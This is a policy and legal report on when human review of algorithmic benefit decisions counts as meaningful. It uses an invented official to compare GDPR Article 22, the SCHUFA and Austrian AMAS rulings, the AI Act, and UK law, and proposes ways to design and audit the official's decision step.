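An invented official, Jonas Keller, makes their answers easier to compare. He works in the office that runs Hanna Brandt's housing allowance, where he approves 200 recommendations a day to reclaim money. He has the formal power to refuse any of them but hardly ever does. In a working day of seven and a half hours, he has at most 135 seconds for each case, which is enough to open a payslip and check a total but not to read a long file. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, he approves about two wrong ones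 a day.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to public agencies, because it lets a parliament authorise full automation. Without such a law, an agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs an official who is involved enough that the decision is not based solely on automated processing.

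The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

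The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that companies could circumvent Article 22 if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. Borrowers would also struggle to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank would not know how the score worked. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

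After the SCHUFA judgment, a score can fall under Article 22 even if a human makes the final decision. Whether it does depends on how strongly that human relies on the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the SCHUFA score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour.

Keller's approvals resemble the banks' refusals. If he approves nearly every recommendation to reclaim money, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision, whatever his formal powers. But a close match between recommendations and decisions does not prove influence. A colleague who worked out each case before looking at the recommendation might reach the recommended result almost as often as Keller does, without relying on the software. The CJEU did not have to address this possibility because the German court's question assumed that the lender relied strongly on the score.

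The judgment should arguably be confined to cases like OQ's, where the gap in her protection arose because one company calculated the score and another used it. Keller's agency does both, so it can explain the whole decision to Brandt. But the worry about circumvention applies equally to a single agency, which could also call its software's output preparatory and have an official sign it.

### The Austrian employment service

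Austrian courts had to decide whether the SCHUFA reasoning applied inside a single public body. The country's employment service had developed AMAS, a statistical tool that used data such as age, gender, education, health and care responsibilities to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work and sort them into groups with high, medium or low prospects. The service planned to make the tool compulsory for its advisers from January 2021, but the data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020.

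The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It reasoned that advisers made the final decision and were instructed, through guidelines and training, not to adopt the result unquestioned. The authority had objected that advisers short of time might routinely copy the score. The court treated this as a question of whether the service enforced its own rules, and considered that question outside the case.

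Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, rejected that reasoning in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It held that the score could be an automated decision even if an adviser had the final say, since the separation between the two might be purely formal. The training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive. The court sent the case back because nobody had established what other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them. It also saw nothing in the statute governing the employment service that would authorise the tool if Article 22 applied.

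Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), writing between the two rulings, use the case to examine what counts as an automated decision after SCHUFA and emphasise the risks to transparency and procedural fairness. In September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the safeguards that persuaded it. Advisers always interviewed job seekers before assessing their prospects. They could see an explanation of the classification and ask a colleague in the office to check whether it was plausible. They also had to correct any value they disagreed with, and the software could not overwrite the correction. Offices tracked these changes so that managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the results.

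The interview is probably the most important of these safeguards. The tool ignored motivation, debts and housing, so an adviser who asked about them had a reason to depart from the score. Keller does not interview anyone, and his screen shows only the total that the software has already used.

The ruling is less convincing about how advisers would have used the score. The court found "no indications" that they would treat it as decisive, given the service's clear instructions and controls, and it rejected expert reports that people tend to adopt such recommendations. But the Polish job centre counsellors also held interviews and could change the result, and they hardly ever changed it. Monitoring could reveal a similar pattern in Austria, but only after the tool was in use. The tool never came into compulsory use, and the service had to delete all the data connected with it after the ban,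 as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. The court therefore relied more on a procedure that was well designed on paper than on a record of decisions.

The ruling may also not have been final. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) noted that the court had not allowed an ordinary appeal but the data protection authority could still file an extraordinary one. The employment service has abandoned the tool in any case. Its head told reporters that too much time had passed and that one would now probably use AI.

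### Who has to prove influence

Two more cases on credit scores concern proof. In a judgment of 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) considered the case of a man who wanted a credit agency to explain the logic behind his score. A mail-order company had looked up the score in 2019, and a lower court found that a bad score could lead such a company to refuse payment by instalments automatically. The higher court held that this possibility was not enough and required a finding that someone had made a particular decision about the man and that the score had played a decisive part in it.

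The German regional court LG Bayreuth made proof easier for the person affected. Its *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) held that if a business pays a credit agency for its services, a court should presume that the score decisively influenced the business's decision unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption makes some sense, because a business is unlikely to buy scores that it ignores. But a business might pay for a score without letting it determine the decision, for example if it uses the score only to choose which files to read first.

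The two rulings are compatible, since a court could require proof of a particular decision and then presume that the score influenced it. Brandt could easily prove the decision, because she has a notice demanding repayment, but it is much harder for her to prove whether Keller thought about her case.

### Guidance from European regulators

Regulators have tried to describe what an official must be able to do. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *Meaningful Human Intervention* as a consultation draft, and planned to issue a revised version later that year. The draft quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". It then sets out questions about the reviewers, the technology, the process and its governance, including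 workload, the order in which information appears on the screen, and whether reviewers have the authority to disagree.

The draft focuses most on information. Reviewers should be able to consider everything relevant to the decision, including facts the algorithm did not use. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. For example, an algorithm might flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late, when a human could quickly see that the worker had been at the dentist. The draft also acknowledges that more information is not always better, since reviewers have their own biases and further questions can burden the person concerned.

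Keller does fairly well on some of these questions, because he can open the payslips and has the authority to refuse. He does badly on workload, and might also do badly on the order of information if his screen shows "income above limit" before anything else. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens states that the document is not a checklist and that context decides, so there is no total score for deciding whether he passes. The document is more useful to an agency designing his job than to a court deciding a dispute about it.

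The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took a different approach. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. This standard is demanding. Suppose Keller became more careful and each day caught one of the two wrong recommendations, but also refused two correct ones. Wrong decisions would rise from two to three a day. He would clearly be making decisions himself, but his involvement would not be meaningful under this definition.

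The EDPS also proposes that where officials rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is automated and oversee it accordingly. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so this is advice, not a rule of evidence. In its example, police in Durham, England, frequently followed the predictions of a risk tool introduced in 2017. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement alone does not establish that. The presumption is easier to defend as a precaution. It lets an agency treat Keller's 200 approvals as automated decisions without first proving that he is deferring.

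### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

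These duties mostly concern what an overseer is able to do. Keller could have a well-designed interface, a clear "refuse" button and training on automation bias, and still approve every case unread. A regulator could hardly blame the software's maker for that. The regulator might have a case against the agency if the workload made oversight impossible in practice, since Article 26 also requires the agency to give overseers the necessary support.

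The Act is narrower than the GDPR in one important respect. Its definition of AI generally excludes software that only applies rules people wrote by hand. The program in Brandt's case adds up wages and compares the total with a limit, so Article 14 probably does not apply to it. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing, however simple.

The start date of these duties has also been in doubt. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as benefits, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR at the same time. In its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) expected the Council and Parliament to negotiate over those changes for at least two to three years.

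### The new UK articles

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 in February 2026. Article 22A writes the standard into statute by defining a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

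Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. The general prohibition has gone, but Article 22B still restricts significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

If Keller's involvement is not meaningful, his agency may therefore continue to reclaim money from people like Brandt, but it must offer them these safeguards. Her case involves only wages, but if the agency also used medical information to decide on a disability supplement, the stricter rule in Article 22B would apply, and it would need explicit consent or a suitable legal basis.

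The statute does not specify how much an official must do. Under guidance on AI that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, issued before the change, reviewers should weigh up a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. This resembles the Dutch draft, and Keller would have the same trouble showing that he weighs up anything in 135 seconds. Article 22D allows ministers to specify in regulations when human involvement is or is not meaningful. That could give agencies certainty, but a government could also use it to count very little human review as meaningful.

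The law may change further. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms in England and Wales, has chosen public sector automated decision-making as one of its new projects.

### Fettering discretion

UK administrative law has older rules that apply however much of a decision is automated, so a claimant who cannot show that a decision was solely automated may still be able to challenge it under those rules. For example, Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) treats public law and data protection as separate grounds in assessing two tools the UK uses for asylum claims.

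An official fetters her discretion when she treats a power to choose as if it left her no choice. In *British Oxygen*, a House of Lords case from 1970, a government department refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The judges allowed such a policy, even a precise one, as long as the department remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

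An agency may therefore treat a software recommendation as its normal starting point. Keller acts unlawfully if he regards the recommendation as binding, or if his manager has told him to approve every one. His 200 approvals do not prove either, because perhaps none of the people affected gave him a reason to make an exception. His response to someone who did, such as a claimant who wrote that repayment would leave her unable to pay the rent, would be better evidence.

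This doctrine is useful only where the law gives the official a choice. Whether Brandt earned more than 1,800 euros in March is a question of fact, so Keller has no discretion to fetter when he answers it. But if the law lets him waive repayment for hardship, he must be genuinely willing to do so. The Australian agencies would clearly have failed this test when they went on cancelling unemployment payments automatically after Parliament had changed "must" to "may".

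### The duty to inquire

The other doctrine, named after a 1976 House of Lords decision about schools in Tameside, requires a public decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Courts usually let the agency decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient.

The duty to inquire can be stricter when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a case suggesting that the Home Secretary must sometimes inquire more thoroughly before detaining migrants than lawyers had assumed. Reclaiming a month's housing allowance is less serious than detention, so a court would probably not apply the same standard in Keller's case.

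He may still have failed in Brandt's case. Two equal payments in one month from an employer who pays monthly are an obvious reason to open the payslips. But an ordinary case with consistent figures may need no further inquiry, so he could lawfully approve many of the 200 within seconds.

The duty also covers the software's inputs. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's advice to councils, warns of difficulties for an authority that cannot explain where key inputs came from or how good they are. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether courts can also require public bodies to collect information about how their systems perform overall. That would matter for an agency that has never measured its software's error rate. Keller's agency could review a few hundred files and discover that the program misreads early wage payments, which Keller cannot discover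 from one file.

### Australia's proposed law

The Attorney-General will lead work on the general law Australia has planned since the Robodebt report, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Until Parliament passes such a law, courts must rely on general principles and each programme's statutes.

Requiring human thought can protect an agency at a citizen's expense, as it did in the 2018 Australian tax case *Pintarich*. The tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to release him from interest on his debt. He relied on it, but the office later demanded the interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court ruled for the office because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to release him.

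If an Australian court applied the same idea to Keller, it would have to ask whether his click expressed a conclusion he had actually reached. A general law could avoid that inquiry by making agencies responsible for what their systems send out. The law would also need to specify the question the human must answer, as the unlawful cancellations showed.

### How the tests compare

None of these tests treats Keller's formal power to refuse as sufficient by itself, but they look for different things.

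| Test | Question about Keller | Most useful proof |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Does the recommendation largely determine his decision? | His decisions on similar cases with and without a recommendation |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Can he consider everything relevant and act on it? | His screen, caseload and instructions |
| EDPS | Does his involvement improve decisions? | An independent check of a sample, including approvals |
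| AI Act Article 14 | Can he understand the output and reject it? | Design documents and tests of the interface |
| UK GDPR Article 22A | Does he take a meaningful part in the decision? | A record of what he examined in the case |
| Fettering | Is he willing to make an exception? | Instructions, targets and replies to people who asked for one |
| Tameside | Did the agency make reasonable inquiries? | The file and a record of who checked it |

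A decision can pass one test and fail another. Suppose Keller's agency adds a program that compares every wage payment with the payslips before a case reaches him. The agency might then satisfy the Tameside duty to inquire in nearly every case, but Keller would have even less to do and his approval would be harder to call meaningful. If the agency instead gave him 20 cases a day and he thought carefully about each, his involvement could be meaningful even if nobody had obtained the payslips. The duty to inquire might then be the better ground for a challenge.

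The tests also differ in how much they depend on accuracy. Only the EDPS definition requires the official to improve the decisions. Under Article 22, an agency could win a case about Keller by showing that he reached his own conclusions, even if it did not know whether he had ever caught a wrong recommendation. This is defensible if the rule is meant to ensure that a person considers the claimant's circumstances, but less satisfactory if people expect it to protect them from the software's mistakes.

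The agency holds most of the evidence. Brandt cannot see how long Keller had her file open, whether he clicked on the payslips, or what his manager told him about refusals. If the court required her to prove that the recommendation decided her case, she would probably need the agency's logs to begin. A presumption like the one in Bayreuth would make the agency produce them. It would put some burden on agencies whose officials do examine each case, but they should find it much easier to prove this than Brandt would to prove the opposite.

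## How to specify a discretion point

The legal tests set a minimum for the human step, but an agency still has to decide what the official's screen shows, how many files she receives and what happens when she disagrees with the software. It should write these choices down before the software goes live, so that an auditor or a court can compare the official's actual work with the design. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments, but the evidence for others is indirect, and for a few there is none.

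### The question and the information

A specification should begin with the question the official answers. The Australian unemployment cancellations show what can happen when officials have no on-screen prompt or instruction to use their discretion, although this evidence comes from one failure, not a controlled trial.

The recommendation also needs a definite role. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk tool called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as it informed the sentence and did not determine it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that this reasoning is circular. A score can improve decisions only if it is allowed to change some of them. The draft guidance from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens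 contains an invented example with a clearer division of labour. At a delivery company, an algorithm selects complaints for investigation by the customer's rating, and an employee judges whether each complaint is specific and serious enough to act on.

The official also needs information that the software did not use. The main evidence is the contrast between Allegheny's hotline workers, who had such information, and the Zurich students, who had none. But most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges misused the extra information they had, so the specification should also state which facts matter and why.

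Officials can get some facts only from the claimant. In an example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an address field is empty because the person has a protected address, so the official may have to ask. Software can show officials when a question is worth asking. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when income records conflict with the income a person declares. Such an alert would have helped Hanna Brandt, but it works only for conflicts that the designers foresaw.

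### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An official who reads "income above limit" before opening the payslips may look at them only to confirm it. One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click to request the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

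| Participants | Chose the right ingredient, all meals | Chose the right ingredient, meals with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Advice with a forcing function | 57% | 27% |

When the advice was wrong, people lost most of their ability to find the right ingredient, and forcing functions restored a little under half of what they had lost. But total accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that participants with a forcing function did slightly worse when the advice was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence for making people think than for having them decide before they see the advice.

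Participants who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong, so an agency should not choose a screen by asking staff which one they prefer. In a review of more than 100 studies, Louise David and colleagues found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares how forcing functions affect trust and overreliance in AI-assisted writing, a very different task from deciding a benefit claim. In recruitment, a 2021 study by Langer and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with their decisions when they read the applications before seeing an automated ranking, but this does not show that their decisions were more accurate. Deciding first also has a possible drawback, since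 it may have made the Douglas County teams quicker to explain away scores that contradicted their first view.

The method seems best suited to questions that an official can answer from the documents. For example, she might enter a claimant's wages for each month from the payslips before the screen shows the software's total. The agency would then also have a record of the answer she gave before any advice could influence it.

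### Warnings and accountability

It is much easier to tell officials that the software makes mistakes, or that they are responsible for the result. Cordula Kupfer and colleagues tested both messages in the personnel selection experiment *Check the box!*. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the researchers planted three errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

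The experiment combined three sets of instructions with two versions of the dashboard (a 3 × 2 design). One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that errors might occur and that they should check all relevant information. The third read that data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the choice and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Half the participants saw one matching score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

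People who received the warning about errors checked more, opening an average of 15 detailed pages in the first task, compared with eight in the group with basic instructions. They also rated their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants in both tasks, while the other group picked 4.10 and then 4.46. Relying on such a warning might therefore make an agency's officials more confident without improving their accuracy.

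The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices. The type of rating significantly affected only the time people spent on the first screen, so the results do not support the researchers' advice to show less condensed data. However, every group found more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement, and with about 30 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants who checked more chose better, but this may be because they were more careful people.

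Older flight simulations give more support to accountability. Kupfer and colleagues report that participants in those simulations showed less automation bias when they were held responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They also cite studies in which people decided better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the outcome. This distinction does not explain Kupfer and colleagues' own result very well, because their participants expected questions about their reasoning.

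A test in a public setting would be more useful. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a repeat of their Dutch school experiment. Before making their decisions, randomly chosen participants learn that they will be held accountable. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat expect this to reduce selective adherence, but their conference abstract reports no results, so it is not evidence that the remedy works.

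Letting officials experience the software's errors in training looks more promising than giving them a notice. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments on industrial process control in which people experienced the system's mistakes during training and later relied on it less. A benefits agency could train officials on a mix of old files, some that the software got right and some that it got wrong, so that they learn to tell the difference.

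### Time, penalties and reasons

The evidence on time per case is mostly indirect. The hurried Polish counsellors rarely disagreed with the software and the Douglas County teams readily did, but the two offices differed in many other ways. An agency can at least measure how long experienced officials need, on average, to answer the question properly without a recommendation. It should staff the office for that average and let difficult cases take longer. If it cannot afford this, it should say so instead of letting an official's signature imply a check she had no time to make.

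The power to override is of little use if officials suffer for using it. The EDPS shares this concern, and *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports it among ethicists. The formal model of bail decisions described earlier supports removing the extra penalty for overriding, and the Kentucky evidence is consistent with the model, but neither tests a rule that protects officials. Such a rule should protect an official whose reasonable override turns out badly, but not one who overrides out of prejudice or without opening the file.

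Caseworkers who use Avola reportedly have to give reasons only when they disagree with it. Requiring reasons for every decision would remove this extra burden on overrides. Green includes written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that still need evaluation, and this report includes no trial of requiring reasons for every decision either. Officials could meet such a requirement with stock phrases. A reason that cites a document, such as "the payslip dated 30 March is for April", is harder to write without reading the file, as long as the software does not draft it.

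If officials must give a reason for every decision and each reason takes a minute to write, an office with 200 cases a day needs more than three extra hours of work each day. Requiring a short reason for every decision is still probably better than requiring a long one only for overrides.

### A limited budget of overrides

In some services an agency cannot allow unlimited overrides, because each one uses up a scarce resource. Pokharel and colleagues model this for homelessness services. Their default policy gives a place in transitional housing to the more vulnerable of two households. A caseworker can give it to the other household if that household would benefit more, but she has only K overrides for T decisions.

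She should use an override only if the gain now is at least as large as the value of keeping it. Let V(t, k) be the total welfare she can expect with t decisions and k overrides left. With t decisions left, including the current one, she should override when the gain is at least:

V(t−1, k) − V(t−1, k−1)

Suppose she has two decisions left and one override. In half of all decisions the default is already best, and in the other half overriding it gains an average of ten extra weeks of stable housing. Saving the override for the last decision is therefore worth five weeks on average, so she should use it now only if it would gain at least five weeks.

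The spread of the gains matters as well as the average. If every worthwhile override gains exactly ten weeks, she should use hers at the first opportunity. But if nine in ten gain two weeks and the tenth gains 82, the average is still ten, and she should let the two-week cases pass. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, multiplying every gain by the same amount doesn't change how often an ideal caseworker overrides, because doubling every gain also doubles the value of waiting. Only the shape of the distribution matters, and rare, very large gains make her more patient.

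The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis. This comparison is descriptive and does not test the model. Caseworkers there shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when it had new vacancies, as the model predicts. They also overrode more on Mondays and early in the financial year, but staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The researchers had to reconstruct the default rule from the data, so an "override" here means a departure from the reconstructed rule, rather than a caseworker's rejection of advice they had seen.

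A budget for overrides makes sense when giving one household a place denies it to another, but not when an official is correcting a mistake. Brandt's wages were below the limit however many claims her officer had already corrected that week. An agency can create such a budget by accident, for example if a manager questions anyone who makes more than ten overrides a month. Officials would then save their overrides for the worst cases and knowingly leave smaller errors uncorrected. The specification for a decision on entitlement should therefore rule out both formal and informal quotas.

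### Second review, feedback and records

A second official added as a safeguard may also defer to the recommendation. In a flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues describe, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Crew members share a screen and can influence each other, so the result is weaker evidence about a reviewer who decides the case afresh without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. That kind of review is more promising, but it takes as long as the original decision, so most agencies could do it only for a sample of cases.

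The sample should include cases that software has not flagged as doubtful. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food assistance payments, in which an AI flags likely errors and people correct them. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors the AI missed, raised the number to 24. With perfect correction, the figures were 21 and 27. The simulation's main assumption is that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged, but it does not show that they do.

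Feedback should help officials learn which of their suspicions are justified. Bail researchers suggested this but did not test it. In an early pretrial experiment, feedback on an algorithm's accuracy made little difference. Feedback on an official's own decisions might do more, particularly if it covers approvals as well as overrides, because an official who hears only about overrides that went wrong will learn to stop overriding.

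The record should show what the official examined, her first answer, the recommendation, her final decision and her reasons. It is mainly useful because others can later check how the step worked. Green, for instance, recommends tracking overrides to detect racial disparities. Keeping the record may not improve any decision directly, and logging which documents were opened could encourage officials to click on files without reading them.

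### Auditing with planted cases

An agency can plant cases with known errors among the real ones to measure how many errors its officials catch. Auditors take old files whose correct outcome they have established, change the names and attach a wrong recommendation. The cases must look ordinary, and the system must stop any resulting decision before it reaches a real claimant. Officials should know that the audit takes place, but not which files belong to it.

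If p is the share of planted errors that officials correct, the number of cases needed to estimate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p(1−p) / m²

For a detection rate near 50% and a margin of ten percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 cases. If officials correct 48 of them, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The formula treats the cases as independent. If a few officials handle all of them, the true margin is wider, because one careless official can miss many.

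The 96 cases measure the office as a whole. Split among six officials, that is only 16 cases each, and the margin of error of about 25 points is far too wide to justify disciplining anyone. Officials may also notice one kind of error, such as a misdated payment, and miss another, such as an unmentioned disability, so an agency that wants a separate rate for each kind needs about 96 cases of each.

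In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the planted rating was two points off, but 55% when it was four points off. An agency that planted only glaring errors could therefore get a flattering audit result. The experts also rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI's output was wrong, so an audit should count corrected decisions as well as expressions of doubt.

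Too many planted errors would distort the result, because people probably search harder when they expect to find something. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI reviewer of financial statements checked more lines when its instructions gave a higher error rate. That experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but it is a good reason to keep planted errors rare.

Measuring the false override rate by planting correct cases would take many more of them, roughly 750 to estimate a rate of about 2% to within one point. It is less work to have someone decide every real overridden case again without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The rate is then the number of mistaken overrides divided by the estimated number of correct recommendations.

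Auditors can also give the same planted files to officials who see no recommendation. With 96 cases in each group, they could measure the recommendation's effect on the detection rate to within about 14 percentage points.

### An example: cancelling a housing allowance

Suppose that under the law, Brandt's agency "may" cancel a housing allowance when a claimant's wages have exceeded 1,800 euros for three months in a row. The word "may" means that the official must also consider whether cancellation is appropriate. The software recommends 200 cancellations a day. A specification could read as follows.

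| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the wages earned in each month exceed the limit? If so, is cancellation appropriate in this person's circumstances? |
| Information | Payslips showing the period of work, the current rent, and the claimant's reply to a letter or call |
| Order | The official enters the monthly wages and a provisional answer before the recommendation appears |
| Time | Ten minutes on average, with no limit for a single case |
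| Power | The official may continue the allowance without anyone's approval, and managers may not set a target for overrides |
| Reasons | Two sentences for every decision, citing at least one document |
| Second review | A second official decides 20 randomly chosen cases a day without seeing the first decision or the recommendation |
| Feedback | Each month, officials see the results of second reviews and appeals in their own cases |
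| Record | Documents opened, provisional answer, recommendation, final decision, reasons and time spent |
| No decision | The allowance continues until an official has answered both questions |

The last rule matters because any staffing plan can fail. If half the office is ill, the agency will keep paying some people who are no longer entitled to benefits, but nobody will lose their rent money just because a deadline passed.

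At ten minutes each, 200 cases take about 33 hours of work a day. Jonas Keller, who approves 200 recommendations alone, could decide 45 at this pace in seven and a half hours of uninterrupted work. If officials spend six hours a day on cases and the rest on calls, training and breaks, the agency needs six of them. Second reviews of 20 cases add more than three hours, and checking overrides adds about another hour. The total is then about 38 hours, which requires seven officials at work each day, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

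Over a quarter with 60 working days, the office decides 12,000 cases. The 96 planted cases add less than 1% to the caseload and take about 16 hours. Suppose second reviews suggest that 5% of recommendations are wrong, officials catch 50% of the errors in the planted cases, and they override 1% of correct recommendations. At those rates, officials prevent 300 of 600 wrongful cancellations and wrongly continue 114 allowances. Most people would regard this as a good result, because a claimant who wrongly loses an allowance may lose her home, while an allowance that wrongly continues costs the agency money.

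The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and the agency should test it in a pilot. If officials given 20 minutes catch far more planted errors, ten is too short. If they catch no more, the obstacle is probably something else, such as missing documents. Before the launch, the agency should also decide how low a detection rate would make it stop, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds.

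Managers may decide to improve the software instead of paying seven salaries. If the program assigned wages to the month in which they were earned, it might recommend far fewer wrongful cancellations. The remaining errors would be rarer and perhaps harder to spot, so the agency would have to measure the detection rate again.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Green doubts that better design can make human oversight an effective safeguard. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on the human role in government algorithms. He classifies 20 as restricting solely automated decisions, 14 as emphasising human discretion and seven as calling for meaningful human input. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, which is to check systems that agencies adopted because the systems predict better than people do. He considers this checking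 harder than making the predictions.

Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can praise its software as more objective than its staff, then answer every criticism by pointing out that the staff have the final word. Austria's employment service, for example, advertised its algorithm as objective and precise but also called its result just a "second opinion". Green argues that if an algorithm is so unreliable that officials must override it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

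Even perfect oversight would not always answer this objection. An official who corrects every false match from a facial recognition system makes it harder to argue that the police should not use facial recognition at all. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly warns that detailed questions about human intervention can distract from the possibility that the decision itself is unethical.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and he would rule out some uses, such as predictive policing. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely make decisions that need little discretion. People alone should make highly discretionary decisions if the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people should also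 decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency would then have to show through laboratory experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, that its officials can oversee the system. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public or an elected body approved its report. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

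The evidence may be less bleak than Green suggests. He acknowledges the Allegheny findings but wrote before the Colorado trial, which also suggests that officials can work well with a score. These are a few favourable cases from one field. They show that oversight can work, but they don't justify presuming that it will work in another agency.

Another reply is that Green demands more of new systems than of old ones. The Dutch student grants officers, who gave girls less money than boys, were never required to prove beforehand that they judged fairly. While an agency gathers evidence, its existing errors continue. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. That is true, but those reforms may also lack evidence.

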